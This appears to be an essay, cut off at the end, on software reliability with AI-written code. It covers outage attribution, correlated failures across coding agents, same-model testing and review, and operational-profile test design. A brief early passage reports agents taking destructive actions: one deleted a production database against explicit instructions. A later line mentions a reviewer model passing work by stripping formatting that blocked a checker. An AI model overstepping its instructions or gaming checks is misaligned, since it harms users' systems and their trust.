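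Companies also have reasons to prefer one definition over another. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it benefits if customers attribute an outage to human error. A newspaper gets a better story if AI is to blame. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November the company revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. The change is sensible whichever account is right, but it isn't evidence about what caused the outages.

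Microsoft's statement about AI and its November outage probably rules out the possibility that an AI agent changed the servers that day, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped with the July update.

Agents that act on live systems cause a different kind of failure. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated an environment it was working on, which interrupted a cost-reporting service for 13 hours, according to the *Financial Times*. Amazon blamed user error and badly configured access controls. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database after the customer had told it to make no changes. The software in both cases may have been sound until the agent ran a destructive command. Limiting what an agent may do without approval would help prevent such failures, but it would not fix a connection leak in code that an agent wrote months earlier.

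AI can also contribute to an outage by finding a security flaw, even in code that people wrote years ago. Once attackers might know about the flaw, engineers have to patch it quickly and may skip their usual precautions. Cloudflare had an outage like this on 5 December 2025, although a human researcher had found the flaw. Its engineers were protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. One of their changes required more memory for each request, and an internal testing tool couldn't handle it, so they switched the tool off.

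They made this second change through a system that updates every server within seconds. The change triggered a fault that had been in Cloudflare's older proxy software for years, and the program tried to use a value that didn't exist. The fault hadn't appeared earlier because nobody had switched off that type of rule before. The failure affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for roughly 25 minutes.

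If AI systems find security flaws faster than people did, engineers will have to make more of these urgent changes, and each one puts running software into a state it may never have been in before. An investigator might reasonably link a resulting outage to AI, but it would be a mistake to count it as a failure of AI-written code.

### What records would settle the question?

A fair comparison of agent-written and human-written code requires knowing who wrote each piece of code, which failures it caused and how much use it has had. Version control already records which commit added each line. If every commit also recorded whether an agent or a person wrote the code, investigators who found a faulty line could look up which one wrote it. When two faults combined to cause an outage, as in Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, the outage record should list both.

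Use, or exposure, is the denominator. Without it, a company that wrote most of its code with people would probably find that most of its outages came from human-written code. The following invented figures show how much the denominator can matter:

| Code | Outages in a year | Requests that ran the code | Outages per billion requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All human-written | 30 | 600 billion | 0.05 |
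| Human-written, over a year old | 15 | 500 billion | 0.03 |
| Human-written, under a year old | 15 | 100 billion | 0.15 |
| AI-written, all under a year old | 10 | 100 billion | 0.10 |

At one company, AI-written code caused a third as many outages as human-written code but was twice as likely to cause one per request. Much of the human-written code was older, and users had already found many of its faults. Compared with human-written code of the same age, AI-written code was less likely to cause an outage per request. The company would also have to compare code written for similar tasks, since agents might get the easy tasks and people the ones involving payments or failover.

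Dividing by the number of requests is still wrong for failover code, because ordinary requests never run it. The company would have to divide by the number of failovers instead.

The comparison would also need many outages. Suppose AI-written and human-written code have had equal exposure, and AI-written code fails 1.5 times as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 95% confidence level, a researcher would need about 200 outages in total, assuming they are independent. Few companies have had that many serious outages with a known cause, so researchers would have to pool records from several companies or count smaller failures as well.

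Authorship is hard to record accurately. *Will It Survive?* examines 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents. Agents had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, agents and people had both contributed in 22%, people had made all of them in 6%, and the rest were unclear. Labels also miss a lot of AI use. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the commits in Codex's pull requests carried any sign of an agent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in a sample of AI research projects, and describes this as a minimum.

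When AI-written code isn't labelled, it gets counted as human code, which makes the failure rates of the two look more alike. If AI-written code fails 1.5 times as often as human code, but 30% of the code labelled as human was written by AI, the measured ratio falls to about 1.3. Xia and Miller warn of this bias in their own data, and it may also have affected the studies that found no difference.

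There is also less and less human-written code to compare with AI-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, only about one pull request in ten had no AI label by April 2026, and those were probably not typical work. A company could still get a fair comparison by randomly choosing some tasks for people to do without AI, recording whether a person or an agent wrote each change, and tracking every change for several years. This would be slow and expensive, and the agents would be long out of date by the time the rarest faults appeared.

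## Do AI-written programs, tests and reviews share blind spots?

A test or review catches a fault only if the tester or reviewer avoids the programmer's mistake. When one AI model writes the code, the tests and the review, it may make the same mistake in all three. Using different models might not prevent this, since they learn from much of the same material.

Reliability engineers met the problem of shared blind spots long before AI, in N-version programming. This method runs several separately written programs and uses the majority's answer. The usual argument for it assumes that the programs fail independently. Few projects used it because writing three versions cost about three times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026).

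### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simple missile-defence system. The program reads radar points, checks 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

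Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the program rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This second fault caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but the first program failed on every input where the other did.

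Faults found in only one program tended to be more ordinary, such as a missing assignment. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch these faults more easily, which would leave mostly shared faults in the finished programs. If so, a second programmer is most likely to repeat the faults that stay latent longest.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why this can happen even if the programmers never communicate. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. Two programmers who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

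P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ(x)

where p is the average failure probability of one program. Independence would give p² alone. The variance is never negative, and it's zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose each program fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on one input in a million. Now suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on each one, and neither fails on the rest. Each program's average failure rate is still one in 1,000, but the two now fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

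Littlewood and Miller extended this in 1989 to programs written in two different ways. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Using different AI models could therefore greatly reduce shared failures if different inputs were hard for each model.

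### The experiment with coding agents

In 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification. They used 23 models in five coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode), and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. Of the 69 attempts, 12 didn't produce the required program, five crashed at once and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 tests. The failure rates given earlier are for the other 48 programs, 27 of which never failed on a million random inputs.

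Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. This comparison understates the correlation, because about 85 of the expected 115 involve the worst program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and would often fail alongside others by chance. Among the Pascal programs alone, Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

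The published totals are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of those programs failing on no others. If two programs each failed independently on 419 inputs in a million, both would fail on about one input in 5.7 million. The shared failures appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents, but none of Codex's 11 programs failed on any input.

The main cause was that many of the programs calculated the wrong circle. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Checking this requires the smallest circle that encloses the points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if every angle of the triangle formed by the points is 90 degrees or less. If one angle is greater than 90 degrees, the circle through the points is larger.

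For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5, and the third point lies well inside it. The circle through all three points has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but a program that wrongly uses the circle through all three calculates 13 and reports that they don't. Moving the third point down to (5, 0.1) leaves the correct radius at 5 but increases the wrong one to about 125.

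For the first triangle, the mistake changes the answer only if the given radius is between 5 and 13. Many inputs therefore don't reveal it, which helps explain how so many programs with the mistake passed 200 tests.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake seems to come from difficulty, since the question has one right answer. Some of the programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro are a better example of ambiguity. They measured an angle from the other side, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ after rounding, much like the cosine fault of 1986.

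The 419 failures per million are not a probability of failure on demand, because uniformly random inputs do not follow an operational profile. Knight and Leveson argued that each of their random inputs represented an unusual event, since real radar readings hardly change from one scan to the next. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would take about 20 years. But the circle fault could cause failures more often in use than in the experiment, because an object moving in a straight line leaves radar points that are nearly in line and form very flat triangles.

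### What majority voting removes

Ron and colleagues then simulated majority voting for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst groups still failed 419 times.

If 18 programs share the circle fault, the averages divide as follows:

| Source of failures | One program | Majority of three |
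| --- | --- | --- |
| The 419 inputs on which 18 programs fail | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | Less than 0.1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed almost every failure that occurred in only one program, including the worst program's roughly 10,000, but it did little about the shared fault. About 38% of single programs had that fault, and in 31% of the groups of three, at least two programs had it and could outvote the third.

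Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. That seems right for protecting against an unusually bad program, which a team couldn't have recognised from the 200 tests it passed. The strategy protects much less against a mistake that many models make. Any one of the Codex programs would have done better than the average group of three, although nobody could have known this before running the programs on a million inputs.

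### Twelve models and 224 problems

Results from one specification may not hold for others. In a broader study, Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the rest in pairs.

If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the same T tests, the number of shared failures expected by chance is E = F₁F₂/T. Nogueira and colleagues compare this with the observed number O:

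Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))

Z is around zero if the programs fail independently, and positive if they share more failures than chance would produce. Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. The expected overlap is 0.9 tests and V is 0.49. Z is then (3 − 0.9)/√0.49, or 3, if they fail the same three tests, and about 0.1 if they share only one failure.

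Failures seem to coincide more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs, but by less than the difference in average Z suggests. The average was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of this rise may come from the number of tests, because each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. Two programs with exactly the same failures get the maximum Z, which is 3 with ten tests but 4.4 with 20. As a share of the maximum, the average rose only from about 68% to 77%. The proportion of pairs with a statistically significant overlap also rose modestly, from 66% to 72%.

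Majority voting helped a little, raising the share of fully correct solutions from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote every program in a group, the figures were only 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language helped slightly, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

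No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was fully correct 98% of the time, while its most reliable pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, was fully correct 97% of the time. When programs vote, weaker ones can outvote a stronger one that is right.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. For another, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and none of the strongest models wrote any.

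Most of the twelve models were small or fairly old, such as Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The strongest models, which included GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1-mini, had failures that overlapped less with those of other models, so combining current models might help more. But two solutions by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

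### Tests by the model that wrote the code

A test can trigger a fault and still miss it if the expected result is wrong. Someone who shares the programmer's misunderstanding may write a test with the same mistake. For example, if a program should round half a cent up but rounds it down, a model that reads the code may write a test that expects the lower price, and the test then passes because of the fault.

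Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models. Each model wrote short Python programs, and the researchers kept faulty ones that passed at least half of the benchmark's tests. They then had the same model write new tests. Tests written after the code in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation with only the task description.

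Both sets of tests ran at least 95% of the lines on average, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than tests by models that had seen the code, but they detected more, probably because their expected outputs were correct more often. Neither giving the model the description as well as the code nor asking it to reason step by step helped much. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than showing the model the code.

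The 25% is still low. The models may have misunderstood the task in the same way twice, or chosen inputs that were too ordinary. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't have other models or people write tests for the same programs, so the study can't separate these explanations. Most of the five models were also cheaper ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* found an even larger problem with expected results. AI-written tests triggered 32% to 39% of 6,066 faults, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1% to 2%. The 6,066 faults were the most difficult for each task, after the researchers removed more than half of the faulty programs because almost any test would trigger their faults.

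*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compares two models more directly. Claude Sonnet 5 first wrote tests for four Python projects. A tool then made small deliberate changes to the code, and either Sonnet 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrote more tests to catch the changes that the first tests had missed. Sonnet 5 caught 78% of those missed changes on average, and GPT-5.6 Terra caught about 18 percentage points more.

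The second model's advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 35 points. One run accounts for much of the advantage, and part of it comes from technical failures such as replies that the system cut off. In an earlier experiment by Otterson, almost all of the apparently overwhelming advantage came from an output limit that shortened one model's answers. Fixed rules produced the deliberate changes, so Sonnet 5 would not necessarily make the same mistakes itself.

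Human-written tests can also miss many bugs. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python projects, while the existing human-written tests detected 17%. But the models received information relevant to each bug, and the human tests were general-purpose. The result suggests that a model can write a good test when told roughly where to look, but not that it would find the bugs unaided or do better than a person with the same information.

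### Reviews by the same model or another one

A review might avoid the problem of wrong expected results, because the reviewer can reason about the code directly. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 contest problems, then review their own and each other's solutions without running the code. The reviewer could keep or replace each solution.

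| Author | Passed without review | Passed after review by Opus 4.7 | Passed after review by GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so many of its mistakes were not strictly blind spots. Opus 4.7 fixed only five more. Each reviewer fixed three of the ten problems that Opus 4.7 had failed.

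Using a different model as the reviewer did not always help. GPT-5.5 made Opus 4.7's solutions worse overall, sometimes by replacing a working method with a faulty one. Xiang and colleagues think the reviewer's ability relative to the author's may matter more than whether the two are different models. In one case, Opus 4.7 repaired a program only by removing formatting marks that had stopped the checker from reading it.

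Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten the two Opus reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because the pair used two different models.

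Song also measured how often two reviews found the same errors. Of the errors found by at least one of the two reviews, both found 52% on average when Opus 4.6 wrote both, and 37% to 46% when another company's model wrote one of them. Only ten of the 30 items were code, and on those a fresh review by Opus 4.6 scored highest. A program decided which errors each review had found, and it could credit a review for naming the right line without identifying the problem. Some of the original records were also incomplete, so the study is weak evidence for any exact percentage.

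It's unclear whether this overlap will shrink as models improve. Song cites a study by Kim and others of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. But when models wrote programs, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. The results may differ because a program can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can be wrong, but neither study tested this.

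### Hazards that models recognise only when asked

Models can identify some hazards they overlook in their own code if they are asked about the relevant condition. *The Bug That Shipped* (KatanaLarp, 2026) reports more than 3,700 trials that a pseudonymous developer ran on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models wrote code for ten common tasks, each with a hazard that would appear only in production, and then reviewed their own work in the same session. They noticed the critical deployment hazards in 13% of general reviews, but identified the hazard every time the developer asked directly about the relevant condition.

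One task was to write a function that retries a failed request to another service. The models' code made every client wait one second, then two, then four. If the other service fails briefly, thousands of clients can then retry at the same times, which may keep it from recovering. Adding a random amount to each wait spreads the retries out. General reviews caught the problem between 4% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. When asked what would happen with 1,000 clients, all the models explained the problem and recommended random waits.

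The gap was wider when the hazard depended on how a company would run the program. The models wrote a scheduler that worked correctly as a single copy, but two copies on different servers would each run every task, which could charge a customer twice. General reviews by four of the five models never identified this problem, and the fifth model's reviews identified it 8% of the time. In another task, the code loaded a whole database table into memory before exporting it. A review wrongly praised the code for reading the table one row at a time. When asked about a table with 500 million rows, the model calculated that loading it would take about 500 GB of memory and crash the program.

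The models could therefore identify these hazards when asked about them directly, but usually missed them otherwise. This should be easier to correct than the circle mistake, where many programs contained a wrong calculation. But someone who asks about 1,000 clients or two servers has already identified the condition that triggers the failure. A perfect score on direct questions also doesn't show that the answers are reliable, because a model that reported a problem every time would score 100% too. Checking reliability requires asking the same questions about code that handles these conditions correctly.

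## How should tests be chosen when the dangerous conditions are rare?

A team can ask an AI model about 1,000 clients or two servers only if somebody has thought of those conditions. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed a systematic way to list what a program will have to do and how often, and recommended choosing tests in proportion to those frequencies. This works well for faults that cause frequent failures, but conditions that are rare in use get few tests or none. Reliability engineers have long disagreed about what to do instead.

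### Building a profile from logs

Musa's 1993 description of the method has five steps. The team lists, in order, the types of customer, the types of user within each, the system's modes (such as normal operation or maintenance), the functions users need in each mode, and the operations, which are the separate tasks the program carries out. At each step, the team estimates each item's share of use. If large venues account for 30% of a ticketing system's use, box-office staff for half of that, and refunds for 2% of what those staff do, then box-office refunds at large venues make up 0.3% of all use.

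Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, teach a shorter version that begins by identifying what starts each operation, which can be a person, another system or the software itself, since it may run its own clean-up jobs. They suggest listing between 20 and several hundred operations, with about half an hour of staff time for each. To estimate how often each operation runs, they recommend using logs from an earlier release or a similar system, and they advise programmers to make the code record which operations it runs.

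Suppose a coding agent has written a ticket-booking service, and one week of its logs contains ten million requests:

| Operation | Started by | Requests in a week | Probability | Share of 1,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for events | Customers | 7,200,000 | 0.72 | 720 |
| View a seat map | Customers | 2,300,000 | 0.23 | 230 |
| Book a seat | Customers | 390,000 | 0.039 | 39 |
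| Confirm a payment | Payment provider | 95,000 | 0.0095 | 9.5 |
| Refund a ticket | Customers | 13,972 | 0.0014 | 1.4 |
| Release unpaid seats | The service itself | 1,008 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Cancel an event | Venue staff | 20 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

Cancelling an event would almost certainly get no test, although it might trigger thousands of refunds at once.

The agent could probably produce most of this table in minutes by reading its own code and counting log entries. But a list based on the code would leave out any operation the agent hadn't thought of, such as moving an event to another date, so someone who knows the business should check it.

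The table also doesn't show the operating regime. To add it, the team has to match the time of each request with records of the load and of which database was in use. Logs can undercount requests made during overload, because the service may drop some before recording them.

### For and against testing in proportion to use

If testers draw their tests from the profile, the share of tests that fail is an unbiased estimate of the probability of failure on demand, so it is right on average over many repetitions. Testing in proportion to use also tends to find the most frequent failures first. Musa and Williams illustrate this with two operations, A with 90% of use and B with 10%. Each contains ten faults, and testers have ten hours, enough to find and repair ten faults. If they split the time equally, five faults remain in each operation, and the total weighted by use is 5. If they spend nine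 hours on A and one on B, one fault remains in A and nine in B, and the weighted total is 1.8.

By the same arithmetic, however, the best plan is to spend all ten hours on A, which reduces the count to 1.0 but leaves B untested. The calculation gives the same weight to a failure in B as to one in A. If a failure in B were 20 times as harmful, the best plan would be to spend all ten hours on B.

Hecht and colleagues, whose incident data showed how many serious failures come from rarely executed code, object that proportional testing leaves error handling almost untested, which they warn can lead to disaster in critical systems. They cite *On input profile selection for software testing*, in which Li and Malaiya (1994) recommend spreading tests evenly over the different kinds of input when software must be ultra-reliable. For other software, Li and Malaiya found that the best choice depends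 partly on how much testing the team plans to do and how easy the faults are to detect.

To see why the amount of testing matters, suppose 99.9% of demands come from normal use and 0.1% from failover. One fault makes 1% of normal demands fail, and another makes 10% of failover demands fail.

| Tests | Division of tests | Chance of finding the normal-use fault | Chance of finding the failover fault |
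| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | In proportion to use | 63% | 1% |
| 100 | Half in each regime | 39% | 99% |
| 10,000 | In proportion to use | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Half in each regime | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

*Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, by Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, compares testing methods by how reliable the program is after testers have fixed every failure they found. By this measure, proportional testing is better with 100 tests. It leaves an average failure probability of about 0.0038, compared with 0.0060 for the equal split, because the normal-use fault causes about 100 times as many failures as the failover fault. With 10,000 tests, the equal split is better, leaving an average failure probability of almost zero, compared with about 0.00004 for proportional testing. So Musa's advice suits a team with little time for testing, and Hecht's objection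 becomes stronger the more tests a team can run.

Musa's method makes some allowance for rare operations. Musa and Williams describe a call-forwarding service with 500 tests. Dividing the tests in proportion to use would give 105 to the most common kind of call and none to recovery from a hardware failure, which accounts for one operation in a million. They therefore give every operation at least one test, and critical operations more. They multiply a critical operation's proportional share by the ratio of the failure rate allowed for the whole system to the much lower rate allowed for that operation. For hardware recovery the ratio is 4,000, so it gets 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 tests.

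Two tests are much better than none, since they would expose a recovery routine that never works. But by the zero-failure calculation, two passes rule out only failure probabilities above 78%. Ruling out probabilities above 10% would take 29 passes without a failure.

*An Experimentation with Statistical Testing* (1994) describes how to get more even coverage by choosing random inputs so that the tests exercise every part of a model of the software several times.

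### Oversampling and reweighting

Testers can run many more tests in a rare regime than its share of use would justify, and correct for this when they estimate reliability. Suppose a service has three regimes:

| Operating regime | Share of demands | Chance that a demand fails | Failures per million demands overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal use | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 |
| Overload | 0.09% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
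| Overload during failover | 0.01% | 1 in 5 | 20.0 |
| All use | 100% | | 21.9 |

The service fails on about 2.2 demands in 100,000, and 91% of these failures occur when overload and failover coincide. Of 10,000 tests drawn from the profile, only about one would combine the two conditions. The failure rate estimated from these tests is unbiased, but it is always far from the true rate. About 80% of the time, the tests produce no failures and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, it is at least one in 10,000, more than four times too high.

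Now suppose the team runs a third of the tests in each regime. It will see about 667 failures in the rarest regime, about three under ordinary overload and probably none in normal use. Almost 7% of all the tests fail, which is far above the failure rate in real use, so the team weights each regime's result by its share of demands:

estimated failure probability = Σ wₖ · fₖ / nₖ

Here wₖ is the share of demands in regime k, nₖ is the number of tests there, and fₖ is the number of those tests that fail. The result is 0.0001 × 667/3,333 + 0.0009 × 3/3,333 + 0.999 × 0/3,333, or about 2.1 failures per 100,000 demands. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.

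Testers who leave out repetitive tests see failures sooner than users would. Musa and Ackerman describe a simpler correction for this, which is to divide the measured failure rate by a single "testing compression" factor (2 in their example). A single factor would not work here, because the equal split tests the rarest regime over 3,000 times as heavily as real use does, but normal use only a third as heavily.

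The variance of the stratified estimate is

variance = Σ wₖ² · pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ

where pₖ is the true chance of failure in regime k. Its square root, the standard deviation, shows how far the estimate typically is from the truth:

| Division of 10,000 tests | Normal use | Overload | Overload during failover | Standard deviation, per 100,000 demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn from the profile | About 9,990 | About 9 | About 1 | 4.7 |
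| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 1.7 |
| Most precise | 9,359 | 266 | 375 | 1.1 |

The equal split is less precise than it could be because normal use has so much weight. One failure among the 3,333 normal-use tests would raise the estimate by 30 per 100,000. The most precise division makes nₖ proportional to wₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)). Testers don't know pₖ in advance, but they can estimate it roughly with a small trial.

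Even this division gives the rarest regime 375 tests, about 75 of which would fail. Moving about 6% of the tests out of normal use lets the team find the dangerous fault and also get a better estimate. In this example, at least, both sides of the dispute can get most of what they want.

Finding the fault is still much easier than proving that normal use is safe. If 3,333 normal tests pass, the zero-failure bound for normal use is about 90 failures per 100,000, roughly 40 times the service's true overall rate. Production records can provide the missing evidence with little extra work. If the team has records of ten million normal requests and runs 5,000 tests in each of the other two regimes, the standard deviation falls to about 0.08 per 100,000. This works only if the same version handled all those requests and somebody would have noticed the failures.

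### Using past failures to choose tests

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual tests. If testers choose input x with probability q(x), and it occurs in real use with probability p(x), they count each failure on x as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

In the equal split above, a failure in the rarest regime would count as 0.0003 of a failure. The correction works only if q(x) is above zero for every input that could cause a failure in use.

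Bertolino, De Angelis and colleagues, in *DevOpRET*, used a similar method on Discourse, a discussion platform. They divided the possible requests into 8,802 groups by the types of input, such as an empty string or an invalid date. They then used a program that simulated users to collect data on how often requests in each group occurred and failed. For each of five releases, they drew 1,000 tests, either in proportion to each group's estimated frequency or with extra weight on groups that were likely to fail.

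By the fifth release, an average of 843 of the weighted tests failed, compared with 462 of the tests drawn from the profile. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the weighted estimates usually varied less. About 47% of demands failed under the profile the researchers assumed, so these results are weak evidence about rare failures.

The weighted method was also closer to the truth for 12 of 16 versions of a second system, a train-ticket service. It did worse at two points where the failure rate changed suddenly. One likely reason is that a group with no recorded failures gets no weighted tests. A newly merged fault could easily be in such a group, and no correction can account for a failure that the tests had no chance of finding. Giving every group a small minimum share of the tests would avoid this.

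### Covering combinations of conditions

Overload during failover combines only two conditions. But ten conditions that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations, and testing them all under realistic load could take weeks. Kacker and Rosenthal (1998), at the US standards agency NIST, considered designs from statistical experiments as an alternative to testing every combination. *Combination Testing Strategies* (Grindal, Offutt and Andler, 2004) compares 15 ways of choosing combinations, drawn from more than 30 papers.

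A covering array is a set of tests that includes every setting of every pair of conditions, or of every three or more. Ten on/off conditions form 45 pairs with four settings each, or 180 in all, and six tests cover them:

| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak load | | | | On | On | On |
| Database failover | | | On | | On | On |
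| Empty cache | | | On | On | | On |
| Slow payment provider | | | On | On | On | |
| Disk nearly full | | On | | | On | On |
| Clock change | | On | | On | | On |
| New version being installed | | On | | On | On | |
| Very large event | | On | On | | | On |
| Duplicate messages | | On | On | | On | |
| One server missing | | On | On | On | | |

For any two rows, at least one test has both conditions on, at least one has only the upper condition on, and at least one has only the lower condition on. Test 1 has every condition off. Twelve tests, arranged differently, are enough to cover every on/off combination of any three conditions.

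Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied how many conditions had to combine to cause real failures. They examined failure reports from four kinds of software:

| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| NASA distributed database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

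None of the failures Kuhn studied needed more than six conditions. Yuan and colleagues' study of distributed systems found similar results. Both studies were biased towards failures that somebody could explain, and many of Kuhn's conditions were ordinary input values or settings rather than emergencies.

Covering arrays work less well for emergencies. In each of tests 2 to 6, six unusual conditions occur at once. If the service stops because the payment provider is slow, the test may end before it reaches a fault that occurs only with an empty cache and a very large event. The team could avoid most of this problem by testing each of the 45 pairs separately, which is still a manageable number of tests.

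A covering array also only has to include each combination once. If overload during failover makes one demand in five fail, a single demand under those conditions will probably pass, and a tester needs 14 demands for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Ordinary covering arrays also ignore the order of events, which mattered in most of the multi-event failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. A sensible approach would be to use the array to choose the combinations, then run many demands under each one and vary the order of events where it could matter.

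### When the profile is wrong

The weight of a rare regime is often the least certain number in the calculation. In the three-regime example, overload during failover makes up 0.01% of demands, or about 53 minutes a year at a steady rate of traffic. For the booking service, that would be 52,000 requests, but if they all came from one incident, the team has observed the regime only once. One incident in a year is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average from one in 40 years to more than five a year. If every incident lasts equally long, the service's failure probability could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 11 per 100,000 demands, and more tests would not narrow this range.

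Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, propose giving each weight as a range. They developed the method for systems of cooperating AI models, but the formula applies to any usage log. If m of M observations fall in a regime, its expected share is between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is a small number that represents uncertainty before seeing the log. With s = 2, one hour of overload during failover in a year of 8,760 hours gives a range of 0.011% to 0.034%. A regime that didn't occur all year gets a range of zero to 0.023%, whereas its share in the log is simply zero. These ranges are not confidence intervals, and they depend on what counts as an observation. If the team counted requests instead of hours, the range would be far too narrow.

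The team may also be wrong about ordinary use. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose testing was based on an operational profile. The system's reliability in a beta test differed from what the model had predicted, and the paper attributes this to differences in the profile. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) says that models based on testing time predict reliability poorly, partly because reliability depends on how the software is used.

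Bishop, whose worst-case bound assumes an unchanging profile, also worked out how to adjust it when the profile changes. The program is treated as a set of code segments, and the bound is multiplied by

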